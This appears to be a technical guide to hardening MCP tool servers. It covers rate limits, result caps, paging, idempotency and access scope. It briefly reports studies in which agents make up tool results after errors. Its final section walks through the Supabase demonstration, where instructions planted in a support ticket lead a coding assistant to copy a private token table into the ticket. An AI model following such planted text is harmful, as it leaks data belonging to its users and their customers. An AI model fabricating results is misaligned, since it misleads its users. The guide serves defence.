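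The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, requires only one of the four. Its list of what servers "MUST" do includes "Rate limit tool invocations", along with access controls and the cleaning of outputs. It doesn't specify a number, a period or whose calls to count, so a limit of a million calls a minute would satisfy it.

The MCP server from Splunk, which sells software for searching machine logs, has no rate limits until an administrator sets them, according to Splunk's *MCP Server rate limiting*.

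### The bucket algorithm

The standard way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. (Calling its tokens "credits" avoids confusion with the tokens that make up a model's text.) The operator chooses a burst size *b* and a refill rate *r* in credits per second, and the server keeps a bucket for each caller:

1. The bucket starts full, with *b* credits.
2. When a call arrives, the server adds *r* credits for each second since it last updated the bucket, but never fills it above *b*.
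3. If the bucket holds at least one credit, the server removes one and carries out the call.
4. Otherwise the server refuses the call and removes nothing.

This gives a firm guarantee for any period of *T* seconds, whenever it begins:

`calls that pass ≤ b + rT`

The bucket holds at most *b* credits at the start of the period and gains at most *rT* more during it. Each call that passes uses one credit, and the bucket can't go below zero.

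With a burst size of *b* = 30 calls and a refill rate of *r* = 0.5 calls per second, at most 31 calls pass in any two seconds, 60 in a minute, 1,830 in an hour and 43,230 in a day. The maximum depends mostly on the burst size over short periods and almost entirely on the refill rate over long ones. Allowing bursts suits agents, which often send a batch of calls at once and then send none while the model reads the answers. A rate limit also needs a quota, since few callers have a legitimate use for 43,230 calls a day.

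Splunk's server uses a simpler method, a fixed window, which counts the calls in each clock minute and then resets to zero. Splunk's documentation gives the example of a tool limited to 1,000 calls a minute. A caller could send 1,000 calls just before 9:01 and another 1,000 just after, so 2,000 would pass within a few seconds. A bucket with *b* = 100 and *r* = 15 allows at most 1,000 calls in any 60 seconds and at most 130 in any two seconds.

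The count also has to cover all the machines that run the server. Splunk counts separately on each machine, or node, so four nodes with a limit of 1,000 calls a minute may together accept 4,000. Because any machine can answer any request, a rate limiter needs shared storage. Without it, the operator has to give each machine a quarter of the limit, and callers whose requests are spread unevenly across the machines will hit it early. With a shared bucket, checking the balance and removing the credit must be a single indivisible step, or two machines can both use the last credit.

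### Charging more for expensive calls

Looking up a customer by number may read one row of the database, while searching the free-text notes may read all 50,000. If both count as one call, a limit that is reasonable for lookups is far too loose for searches. The operator can deduct one credit for a lookup and 50 for a search, so that the bucket limits the total credits used rather than the number of calls.

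With *b* = 60 and *r* = 0.5, a caller can use at most 90 credits in any minute, enough for 90 lookups or one search. An unweighted limit of 90 calls would allow 90 searches, which together read 4.5 million rows. The burst size must be at least the number of credits that the most heavily weighted call uses, because a search that needs 50 credits can never run if the bucket holds only 30.

Splunk's per-tool limits are a coarse version of the same idea. An example in its documentation allows 1,000 calls a minute to one tool and 100 to another. But two calls to the same tool can require very different amounts of work, as when `search_customers` is called with a limit of 20 and a limit of 100,000. Equipment in front of the server can read the tool's name from a header but would normally have to open the message to see the arguments. The July revision lets a server ask clients to copy chosen arguments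 into headers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The size argument is a good candidate, but a customer's name is not, because headers tend to end up in the logs of every machine along the way.

Sometimes the server can't tell how much work a call will take until it finishes. It can then deduct an estimate from the caller's allowance, measure the rows read or the time taken, and correct the balance afterwards. The caller can exceed the limit by the amount of any underestimates, so each query also needs a time limit.

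Credits can also represent money. Zavodchik and colleagues recommend a spending limit for each caller and regard these limits as security controls, because an agent with a badly specified goal can run up a large bill as easily as a compromised one. If each address lookup costs 1p, a quota of £5 a day would stop a loop of lookups after 500 calls.

### Whose calls to count

A limit on tool calls is only as reliable as the identity used to count them. Zavodchik and colleagues recommend limits per identity, per session and for the whole server, but the protocol no longer has sessions, and each of the remaining options fails in some way.

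| Count against | What it is good for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| User | Limits the damage from one account | Several people may share a credential, and one person may open many accounts |
| Organisation | Catches many accounts that belong to one customer | One runaway agent can use up everybody's allowance |
| Application | Contains a faulty release of one program | A popular assistant may serve thousands of unrelated users, and the name it declares may be false |
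| Tool | Protects the system behind that tool | One caller can exhaust it for all the others, or use another tool that reads the same table |
| Task | Would match the unit of work best | The server can't reliably tell which calls belong to a task |

Handles don't solve the problem of identifying tasks. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) explains that without sessions, a server can recognise one handle at a time but can't reliably link two unrelated handles to the same caller unless it stores additional information. The credential is therefore usually the best basis for a limit.

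Under a per-user limit, a person with ten accounts can make ten times as many tool calls. Adding a limit per organisation helps if the accounts belong to the same organisation, but accounts opened by strangers with free email addresses don't share one. For those, the operator has to make accounts harder to get, for example by asking for a payment card, or rely on a limit for the whole server.

If an employee runs ten agents in parallel under one account, they share her allowance, so the damage stays within the bound. But each agent gets only a tenth of the allowance on average, and a single stuck agent can use it up and block the other nine. Giving each agent separate credentials would prevent this, provided that their allowances come out of hers.

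An operator can combine several buckets, so that a call passes only if the user, the organisation, the tool and the whole server all have enough credit. If any bucket has too little, the server deducts nothing from any of them. A caller who gets round one limit still faces the others, though combining limits doesn't make any of the identities more trustworthy.

### Jobs that continue after the answer

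A rate limit counts a call when it arrives, but the work may continue long afterwards. With MCP's tasks extension, for example, the client receives a handle immediately and then polls for the status until the job is done.

*The New MCP Specification*, which Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of Akamai wrote shortly before the July revision took effect, describes a new way to overload a server. A client can start a job with almost no work, but the server may need a lot of processor time, memory or database storage to run it. An attacker can send one request and disconnect, and the server will keep working. The researchers recommend resource quotas for such jobs. An honest agent can do the same damage by starting a report and never returning to it.

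The average number of jobs in progress equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long they last. If callers start 30 reports a minute and each takes ten minutes, about 300 run at once, even if every caller stays within the rate limit. A concurrency limit of three reports per user would hold each user to about 18 an hour.

The server must count a job against its limit on running jobs until the work has ended. Cancelling a job may not end the work, since Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires the server only to acknowledge a cancellation. If the server stopped counting jobs as soon as they were cancelled, a caller could start and cancel reports without limit while all of them kept running. A task also has a stated lifetime, which may be unlimited. After it has passed, the server may delete the task's record, but that does not stop a database query that is still running. The operator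 therefore needs a maximum running time that the server enforces by stopping the work.

The previous revision of Model Context Protocol, from November 2025, recommended limiting each requester's concurrent tasks and setting a maximum task lifetime. The extension's security section contains neither recommendation, so an operator who reads only the newer text could easily miss the danger.

MCP's Tasks extension also doesn't require a check that whoever asks about a task is allowed to see it. The original proposal did, as the security company Mindgard points out in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*. An operator who limits concurrency must already record which credential started each job, and can use the same record for this check.

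Status requests need their own allowance. The extension lets the server suggest how often to ask, and the server may limit clients that ask more often. At the extension's example interval of five seconds, a client sends 12 status requests a minute for each job, or 36 for three jobs. If these counted toward an allowance of 30 calls a minute, an honest client would be blocked just for waiting. Chang and McCaffrey kept status requests as pure reads, so any layer of software can answer them from a stored copy.

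Tasks can also prevent some loops. If the server returns a task instead of "report not available", the client software can poll the server and show the model only the finished report.

### When the system behind the server fails

A circuit breaker protects a database or outside service that is already in trouble. It usually works like this:

1. In normal operation calls pass, and the server counts recent failures.
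2. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker opens. The server refuses further calls immediately and doesn't contact the failing system.
3. After thirty seconds, the server lets a single trial call through. If it succeeds, normal operation resumes. If it fails, the thirty seconds start again.

With this breaker, a database that is down would receive five queries and then one every thirty seconds from all callers combined, whereas layered retries can turn a single request into 64 queries. The lighter load would give the database a much better chance of recovering.

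The breaker should count only failures of the system behind the server, such as timeouts and lost connections. If it also counted rejected arguments, an agent that kept sending a date in the wrong format could shut off reports for the whole company. Someone could still open the breaker on purpose by sending queries slow enough to time out, which is another reason to count calls that put more load on the system more heavily toward the caller's limit. Each system behind the server needs its own breaker, so that a broken report database doesn't stop customer lookups. A breaker doesn't stop bulk extraction, because every call succeeds.

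### What the model reads after a refusal

A server can refuse a call by rejecting the web request with status code 429 ("Too Many Requests"), usually with a `Retry-After` header that gives the waiting time. Alternatively, it can accept the request and return a tool result with the error flag set and an explanation in the text.

The way a server refuses a call affects whether the model sees the refusal. Under MCP, clients should show the model errors inside a tool result, but showing it protocol errors is optional. Often only the client's software sees an HTTP 429. This can work well, because software can wait before retrying, which a model often can't do. The agent program in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) retries up to eight times after a 429, with increasing, partly random delays.

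Reading the retry delay from the header is more reliable than guessing it. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, retries a failed tool call after one, two and four seconds, then passes the error to the agent. If a server limited calls over a fixed one-minute window, as Splunk's does, all three retries would fail when more than seven seconds of the window remained.

When the refusal reaches the model, its wording has a large effect. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) replayed benchmark tasks up to a certain tool call, made that call fail and let the agent continue. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, in 24 situations where the server had reached a rate limit. The agents had only the task's tools, with no clock or terminal. The results for each message in the table come from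 360 runs.

| Text the agent received | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone | 5% |
| The cause, then "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause, then an instruction to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |
| The cause, then an instruction to call an unsuitable tool | 66% |
| The cause, then an instruction the agent had no means to follow | 8% |

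The experiment enforced no wait, so the second attempt always succeeded immediately. The 88% result therefore shows that agents will call again when the text tells them to, but it doesn't measure whether they would wait first. Under a real limit, many of those calls would arrive too early. An agent that stops isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the user can decide whether to try again later.

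Both effects are useful to an operator. If the limit will lift in a few seconds, the message should name the call to repeat. If a daily quota is used up, it should give the cause and state that further calls will fail. "Operation failed." is a poor choice in either case, because in more than half of the runs that received it, the model repeated the call without any information that a limit applied. Few servers give this much detail. Xu and Wu also surveyed 150 widely used MCP servers and found 30 rate-limit messages that suggested a next step. Twenty of them said to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

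The shop's messages might look like this:

| Limit | Error text |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | "Rate limit reached. Wait 20 seconds, then call search_customers again with the same arguments." |
| Daily quota | "Daily limit of 300 different customers reached. Further searches will fail until 00:00 UTC. An administrator can approve more." |
| Circuit breaker | "The report database is down. Calls to get_report will fail until at least 14:10." |

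The server can calculate the waiting time from the bucket. If a call needs *c* credits and the bucket holds *x* and refills at *r* credits per second, it will have enough after (*c* − *x*)/*r* seconds, unless other calls use the credits first. For an agent that can't wait, the server can hold a call for a few seconds and then carry it out. Held calls should count towards the concurrency limit, or a caller could pile up thousands of them.

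There is little other evidence on how agents respond to rate limits. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that rate-limit errors hurt agents more than timeouts or incomplete answers. However, it tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now old, and the gap of 2.5 percentage points from a mixture of faults is about two runs out of 80.

A refusal can also lead to a false answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes make up a result even after receiving an error message, and that a silent failure, such as a shortened result, gives them no error to react to. An operator can't prevent agents from making up results after an error, but can avoid causing silent failures. If a server answered a search over the limit with an empty list and no error flag, the assistant would probably tell the employee that no customers live in Leeds.

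### Repeated reads

When an agent repeats a tool call, the server can often return a stored result. The July revision lets servers state how long clients may keep lists of tools and resources, and the contents of resources. It doesn't cover the results of tool calls, so the operator has to store those on the server.

If the shop keeps each answer for 60 seconds, 200 identical `get_report` calls in a minute cause only one database query. Calls that arrive before the first answer is ready must wait for it, or they will all reach the database. The server must also store answers separately for callers with different permissions; otherwise, one employee could receive records that only another may see.

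Stored answers can be out of date. The agent that corrects invoices and asks for the report after each correction would keep getting the old figures and might undo a correction that had worked. The operator can discard the stored report whenever an invoice changes, or at least include the time the server compiled it.

Stored answers make a loop use fewer resources but probably don't end it, as Chen and colleagues' test with blocked repeats suggests. They don't help with the search for Macdonald, because every call in it is different.

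### Repeated writes

Repeating a write can do damage. Suppose an agent refunds £40 to a customer, the payment goes through, and the connection breaks before the response arrives. The July revision requires the client to resend the request under a new request identifier. The server therefore receives what look like two separate refunds, and the customer gets £80.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique string that stands for one intended action, however many times the request arrives. Munjal, in slides for an MCP developer summit, gives three rules for it:

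1. The caller creates the key before the first attempt and uses the same key for every retry.
2. If the server has seen the key before, it returns the stored result and doesn't repeat the action.
3. The server saves the key and the effect of the action together, so that a crash can't leave one without the other.

The payment company Stripe adds a check in which the server rejects a key it has already seen if the key arrives with different arguments. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) copies this check in its simulated billing service. The server also has to store keys for longer than any caller is likely to keep retrying.

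MCP has no standard field for such a key, so the operator has to make it an ordinary argument of the tool. This works when the client's software resends a lost request, because the arguments stay the same. If the model makes the call again itself, the protection works only if it copies the right key.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested what three OpenAI models decided to do after a tool call timed out. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key in all 40 decisions under every wording of the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna also did so in all 40 when it saw no other key. When the prompt also showed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, compared with 39 of 40 when the label was "Alternative key string".

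Leaving the key to the model is also risky when an action takes effect late. Liu and colleagues cite tests with the billing service and five other simulated services in which some requests appeared to time out but went through 90 simulated seconds later. GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of these cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

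The operator can reduce the risk of duplicate refunds by creating the idempotency key on the server. A tool called `prepare_refund` could return the handle `rf_82k`, and `confirm_refund` would pay out only once for that handle, however often the agent called it. If the response to `prepare_refund` is lost, the worst result is an unused draft. Deriving the key from the customer and the amount would be simpler, but it would merge two genuine £40 refunds to the same customer into one.

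Even when duplicates are prevented, an agent may not know whether its action happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted an agent program at chosen moments. With all safeguards on, none of 200 crashes and repeats produced a duplicate, compared with 117 of 200 under simpler set-ups. When Xu switched off the step that checks with the target system after a crash, there were still no duplicates in the 100 cases where the action had already taken effect, but the outcome remained unclear in all of them.

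A server that accepts writes should therefore offer a way to look up an action by its key. The lookup has to distinguish "never received" from "still in progress". If the server returned "not found" for both, an agent could reasonably send a second refund while the first was still being processed.

### Limits in the agent or a gateway

The application that runs an agent can set some limits better than a server can. It has the user's request and handles the calls to every server, so it can detect a loop spread over several servers even when the calls to each one look harmless. Unlike a server, it can also match the limit to the task. *EffGen* allows three tool calls for a simple factual question and 20 for the hardest general tasks, with a five-minute time limit for both.

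A gateway, through which a company routes its agents' calls to many servers, has some of the same advantages. It doesn't have access to the conversation, but it can count one employee's calls across all the servers and stop them in one place.

The operator cannot verify from a tool call that such limits exist. Hou and colleagues found agent programs whose limits were missing or had no effect, and someone with a stolen credential can call the tools from a program that contains no agent. Even a limit that works may apply only to each task separately. If an application stops each task after 20 calls and a user starts 50 tasks, the server can receive 1,000 calls under one credential.

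The operator should therefore set the server's limits as if the agent had no limits of its own. A gateway can enforce them if the operator runs it and the server accepts calls only from the gateway. If the server also accepts direct calls, callers can bypass the gateway's limits.

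## Limiting how much one answer contains

A caller limited to 30 calls a minute can take 600 customer records a minute if each call returns 20, or the whole table at once if one call returns everything. To protect data, the server therefore needs to enforce both a rate limit and a result cap, which is a limit on how much one answer may contain. The Model Context Protocol requires a rate limit but not a maximum answer size, and its example of a tool that returns a list, `list_users`, takes no arguments and returns every user.

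### What a cap can count

| Cap on | Example for the shop | What it bounds | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 20 customers | The number of people in one answer | One row with the whole table packed into it |
| Bytes or text tokens | 10,000 tokens | The volume of text | Many very short records |
| Fields | Name, city and amount owed | The detail about each person | Many rows with few fields |
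| Running time | Five seconds | Load on the database | A fast query with a large answer |
| Estimated cost | 50,000 rows read | Load, before the query starts | A cheap query with a sensitive answer |

Limits on records and tokens work best together. *Pagination Is a Tool-Catalog Discipline* (2026) reports that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, fitted five times more records into the same context by ending each page at a set number of tokens instead of a set number of records. This helps the agent, but each call also releases more people's data. A server with personal records should set both limits and end the page at whichever it reaches first.

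The server has to enforce its own maximum number of rows, whatever limit the caller requests. Otherwise, a model could call `search_customers` with `"limit": 100000` and the server would pass that number to the database. The server can either reject a call that exceeds the maximum or return fewer rows, which saves the agent a failed call. Frees (2025), in *Extending ResourceLink*, recommends returning fewer rows. Even if the model writes a query with a limit of 10,000, the server should send a preview of 10 to 100 records and the total number of matches.

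Time limits can have the same weakness. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, the server for Google's BigQuery database waits 20 seconds for a query by default, then returns a job number while the query keeps running. A hard limit on running time is an optional argument, so an agent stuck in a loop may well leave it out.

Agent programs also cap the size of tool results, but these caps apply only after the data has left the server, and they are easy to raise. Since April 2026, Claude Code has accepted up to 500,000 characters from a tool if the server declares that limit, according to Claude Code Cheat Sheet's *Claude Code v2.1.91* (2026). OpenAI's Codex used to have one limit for all tools but now lets users set a limit for each, according to *Codex CLI v0.152.0 Stable* (2026).

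### Estimating the cost before a query runs

A cap on rows is hard to apply when a query asks for lists inside lists, which GraphQL, a query language for web services, allows. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* describes two limits on such queries. The caller must give a size between 1 and 100 for every list, and one call may request at most 500,000 items (nodes) in total.

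GitHub's example asks for 100 code repositories, 50 issues in each and 60 labels on each issue. Every list stays within the maximum of 100, yet the answer could contain

`100 + (100 × 50) + (5,000 × 60) = 305,100 items`

GitHub uses the same arguments to calculate how many points a query uses. This query counts as one request for the repositories, 100 for the issues and 5,000 for the labels, or 5,101 in all. GitHub divides this by 100 and rounds the result to 51 points. An ordinary user has 5,000 points an hour, enough for 98 such queries, which could return up to 30 million items, though GitHub's limits on computing time would probably stop the user much earlier.

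The service-management company Xurrent has the same limit of 500,000 nodes and checks it before the query runs. A training exercise in Xurrent's *GraphQL* asks for 100 requests, 100 pieces of equipment for each request and 100 contracts for each piece of equipment. The server rejects the query because it could return a million contracts.

*A Principled Approach to GraphQL Query Cost Analysis* (Cha, Davis and Wittern, 2020) describes how to calculate an upper bound on a query's cost without executing it. The bound can be far too high. *Learning GraphQL Query Costs (Extended Version)* (2021) gives the example of a query that could return 100 programming languages for a project that uses five. A strict limit on estimated cost would refuse many harmless queries like this one, so a looser limit with a time limit is probably better. GitHub stops any request that runs longer than ten seconds and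 then deducts extra points from the caller's allowance.

A limit on how much work a query does can't replace a limit on what it discloses, or vice versa. Adding up all debts may require reading 50,000 rows but returns a single number, while looking up one customer's medical exemption reads only one row but reveals private information.

### Paging

With paging, the server divides a long answer into parts and the caller asks for them one at a time:

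1. The agent calls `search_customers` with `{"overdue": true}`.
2. The server returns the first 20 customers and a cursor, a string such as `c_7f3a` that marks where it stopped.
3. The agent repeats the call and adds `"cursor": "c_7f3a"`. The server returns the next 20 customers and a new cursor.
4. The last page has no cursor.

Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) defines paging only for lists of tools, prompts, resources and resource templates, so a tool that returns customer records has to take its cursor as an ordinary argument. Two of the protocol's rules are still worth copying: the server decides the page size, and the client must not interpret or alter the cursor.

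Paging slows extraction but doesn't prevent it, because a client can follow the cursors to the end of the table. With the bucket from the previous section (a burst of 30 calls, then one every two seconds), the 2,500 calls needed to read the shop's whole table take about 82 minutes.

Frees prefers numbered positions to cursors because programmers can jump to any page and read the addresses easily. Being able to jump to any page also lets a caller request ten pages at once. With cursors, each call has to wait for the one before, though a caller can still run several searches in parallel. The operator can also stop issuing cursors after ten pages, for example, and ask the caller to narrow the search, but a crawler would do so and continue. The daily quota sets the firm limit. If the shop allows access to the records of 300 different customers a day, the search ends after page 15.

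### Which customers are overdue?

Suppose 840 of the shop's customers have an overdue bill and an employee asks her assistant which ones.

| Design | What the server returns | Customers disclosed | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every row | 840 records | 840 | 1 |
| Capped page with the total | 20 records and the number 840 | 20, or all 840 if the agent reads every page | 1 to 42 |
| Computed answer | "840 customers owe £96,000; 130 are more than 60 days late" | None by name | 1, if the operator foresaw the question |

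A tool that returns every matching row gives a complete answer in one call, but if the model leaves out the filter, the tool returns all 50,000 customer records.

If a user wants to phone the worst debtors this morning, a capped page is enough as long as the server sorts by debt. The debtors' exact order on the page matters less than whether they appear on it. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, gave five models lists of files and asked which file needed changing. Better sorting put the right file first in about 70% of lists instead of 50%, but no model's accuracy changed by more than three percentage points. The models found the right file wherever it appeared on the page.

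A computed answer discloses the least, but the one in the table gives only a number, and she asked which customers. The operator has to find out what people want the list for. If they want to send reminders, a tool called `send_overdue_reminders` can do that on the server and return only the number sent. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends this kind of tool, for example one that finds a free time and books a meeting, instead of separate tools that list users, list events and create an event. One mistaken call could then send 840 emails, so the tool should ask for confirmation first.

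The server must do the calculation. If the model filters the rows with its own code, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes, the operator has already released every row.

A server can also check details against its records without returning the records to the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode. Thirteen agents each handled 87 requests, with a user who knew her street.

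- When the search returned only the first match and that was the wrong person, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations.
- When it returned both, agents revealed the other customer's data in nearly a third.
- With house numbers partly masked, agents read out the other customer's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.
- When the server asked for the street and returned an account only if it matched, none of these things happened. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, against 66.0% with no second customer.

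The last design answers anyone who knows the street, so it still needs a proper sign-in.

### Partial lists that look complete

The main danger of a cap is that the model treats a partial result as complete. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tests agents in a simulated office where most searches return at most five results. Although the tool descriptions state this limit, models that receive five calendar events sometimes answer as if there were no others.

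Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label the source code of 418 lookup tools. Of the tools in MCP servers and agent toolkits that capped their results, 85 (40%) gave no sign that more records might exist. In 73 of these, the service behind the tool had sent such a sign, but the tool dropped it. For example, the payment company Stripe marks a partial list with a field called `has_more`, which its `list_customers` tool leaves out. MCP has no standard field for marking an answer as partial. Its `resultType` field reads `complete` even on a truncated list, because it records only that the call has finished.

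The same team measured how much a sign helps by asking agents to do something irreversible, such as cancelling a passenger's reservation, when two records matched the name. The right response was to check which one the user meant.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted at once | Three newest models acted at once |
|---|---|---|
| The first match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
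| The first match and the total, two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When given the total, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) always opened the second record. The vague note also stopped them from acting when only one record existed, a problem that an exact total avoids. As Frees points out, the server must count only records that the caller may see, or the total will reveal that others exist.

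Other evidence suggests that agents may not request later pages. Petrova and colleagues examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. For two of its tools, 37% and 28% of answers exceeded 8,000 tokens, and no agent asked for a second part. The logs come from a single deployment, and agents looking for a file may have had less reason to be thorough than agents about to cancel a flight. An operator shouldn't assume that agents will request more pages or that they won't. Unless the agent can finish the task with the first page, the notice that more remains has to be very clear.

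### Cuts in the wrong place

Cutting a server's answer after a fixed number of characters can do more harm than good. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults on Linux computers. The program around the model had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, and every cut left invalid JSON, the structured format the tools used. Data at the end of a result was lost most often. Among the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%.

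When the researchers reintroduced this fault in a controlled test, the agent still found the cause in 15 of 15 runs, against 14 of 15 without the fault. It could find the same evidence through other tools, but the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and to 76 when the researchers also reversed the order of the fields. On a larger recording from a real system, where the evidence was only in the lost part, the agent named the cause in none of five runs, compared with three of six when the results arrived whole. The sample is small, but the fix, which is to cut results between records and keep the structure valid, takes little work.

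### Caps that are too small

A small cap multiplies calls. If each record takes 100 tokens, the 840 overdue customers fill 84,000 tokens at any page size, but the model reads the earlier pages again before each new call:

| Customers per page | Calls for all 840 | Tokens the model reads in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 168 | 7.1 million |
| 20 | 42 | 1.8 million |
| 100 | 9 | 0.4 million |

Anthropic suggests treating many redundant calls as a sign that the page size needs adjusting.

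A notice can also reduce the calls by offering something better than the next page. Anthropic advises developers who truncate an answer to steer the agent towards small, targeted searches, though it gives no figures for the effect. In *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, each reply includes the page number, the number of pages and a hint about what the page contains, so that the agent can stop once it has the answer. The shop's reply might look like this:

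```json
{
  "customers": ["...20 records..."],
  "total": 840,
  "next_cursor": "c_7f3a",
  "notice": "Showing 20 of 840, largest debt first. Add city or min_days_overdue to narrow the search. For totals, call summarise_overdue."
}
```

The notice names the filters and the summary tool before the agent has any reason to page through all 840.

### A separate route for exports

Caps can prevent legitimate analysis of large data. Some WorkBench tasks required the agent to give work to whoever had the fewest or most tasks. No agent could do this with five results per search and no tool that listed people, so Styles and Miller had to raise the cap on task searches to 200. A tool that counted tasks per person would have solved the problem while returning much less data. But an operator can't foresee every calculation, and some work, such as training a sales forecast, requires the rows themselves.

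Frees proposes a second channel for such work. The tool returns a short preview, the total and a link, and the user's application fetches the full data through the link without passing it through the model. The links expire because a model may try dozens of queries before it settles on one. This solves the problem of long answers but doesn't protect the data, because the link opens with the same credential as the search, so a caller can follow it too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) similarly recommends that agent programs bound every result while keeping the full output retrievable. On a server with personal records, the operator must also decide who may retrieve the full output.

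An approved route could work as follows:

1. The agent calls `request_export` with a query. The server returns a request number and no rows.
2. The server counts the matching rows and shows the query, the count and the account's name to a designated person, on a page outside the chat.
3. If that person agrees, the server writes the file to a location that the operator chose in advance, so neither the model nor a planted instruction can pick the destination.
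4. The server deletes the file after a day.

The analyst gets complete data and can run any calculation on it, and the capped tools can stay strict for everyone else. But the analyst has to wait for approval. If that takes a week, people will page through the list or borrow the credential for the quarterly mailing, so recurring exports should have a standing approval limited to one query and one destination.

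## Limiting what a caller may reach

Scope is the set of operations and records that an access credential permits. It determines whether a caller may see the customer table at all, whereas a rate limit only slows down copying and a result cap only makes each answer smaller. In OAuth, the sign-in system that MCP uses, "scope" has a narrower meaning, a short label inside the credential such as `customers:read`. These labels work well for whole tools but badly for individual records, so a server needs several layers of scope and has to look up their rules in different places.

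| Layer | The shop's rule for a sales employee | Where the server finds the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Server | The credential works on the customer server, not on payroll | Audience field of the credential |
| Tools | Customer search, but not exports | Labels in the credential |
| Read or write | Read only | Labels in the credential |
| Rows | Customers in Yorkshire | Her entry in the shop's staff system |
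| Fields | Name, city and amount owed, but not date of birth | Her role in the staff system |
| Time | Until 15:00 today | Expiry field of the credential |

Each layer needs its own check, because a read-only credential, for example, can still read the whole table.

### One call through the checks

Suppose the employee has signed in and her assistant now holds a credential with these contents:

```json
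{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-118",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "customers:read orders:read",
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The fields name the sign-in service that issued the credential, the user, the server it is for (its audience), the labels, and the expiry time in seconds since 1970. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the credential with every request, so the server repeats its checks each time. When the assistant calls `search_customers` with `{"city": "Leeds", "limit": 20}`, the checks run roughly in the order that GitHub's *How to build secure and scalable remote MCP servers* gives:

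1. The server looks for a credential. If there is none, it answers with status 401 and tells the client where to sign in and which labels to request.
2. It verifies the signature, which proves that the sign-in service issued the credential and that nobody has altered it.
3. It checks the expiry time and the audience. If either is wrong, the answer is again 401.
4. It reads the user from `sub` and looks up her current permissions, since she may have changed jobs after signing in. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on the labels alone as a common mistake.
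5. It checks that the credential has the label for this tool, `customers:read`. If not, the answer is 403.
6. It writes the database query and adds her restrictions:

```sql
SELECT name, city, amount_owed FROM customers
WHERE city = 'Leeds' AND region = 'Yorkshire' LIMIT 20
```

The model supplies the city, but the server takes the region from the staff system, so no tool argument can change the region. If a planted instruction makes the assistant search for London, which is outside that region, the query returns nothing. GitHub recommends applying the same restriction to stored answers, calls to other services and log entries.

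These limits depend on the server requiring a credential, which MCP leaves optional. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that Bitsight, a cyber-risk company, found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorization controls. That may be fine for a server that provides a public timetable, but one that holds customer records can't restrict who sees them if it can't identify the caller.

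### The user's permissions as a ceiling

An agent should never reach more than the person it works for. In general, a call should reach only what all three of these allow:

`reach = user's permissions ∩ credential's scope ∩ server account's permissions`

An agent should not be able to reach more than its user can. Otherwise, a dishonest employee could read payroll records by asking her assistant for them. The same limit restricts confused deputy attacks, because an attacker who plants instructions in a complaint can reach only the records open to the user whose assistant reads it. The attack can still do harm, especially if that user has broad access, as a finance director does. The agent's credential should therefore usually permit less than the user may do. An assistant that summarises complaints doesn't need the customer search, even if its user does.

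Some agents, such as one that checks stock levels every night, have no user. The operator should give each of these agents its own account, with access only to what its job needs.

The last term in the formula is the account through which the tool server connects to its database. Developers often choose an administrator account because it never causes a permission error. Every restriction then depends on the server's own code, and a single query without the region condition exposes all the customers. The database can provide a second check. In PostgreSQL, a feature called row-level security lets the operator attach a rule to a table:

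```sql
CREATE POLICY own_region ON customers
  FOR SELECT USING (region = current_setting('app.region'));
```

The tool server sets `app.region` at the start of each request, and the database then applies the rule even to a query that omits the condition. This is safe only for queries the server writes itself. A caller who can send free-form SQL may be able to change the setting, so a free-form query tool needs a separate database account for each region. Administrator accounts are typically exempt from these rules.

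### The Supabase demonstration

The support-ticket demonstration against Supabase's tool server in 2025 showed what this exemption can do. The researchers, from General Analysis, didn't attack a real customer. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes their account of the scenario:

1. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for a coding assistant. They tell it to read a private table, `integration_tokens`, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message.
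2. A developer asks the assistant in the code editor Cursor to list the latest tickets.
3. The assistant reads the ticket and may follow the instructions. It works through an account called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security, so the database lets it read the private table.
4. The assistant writes the contents into the ticket, where the attacker can see them.

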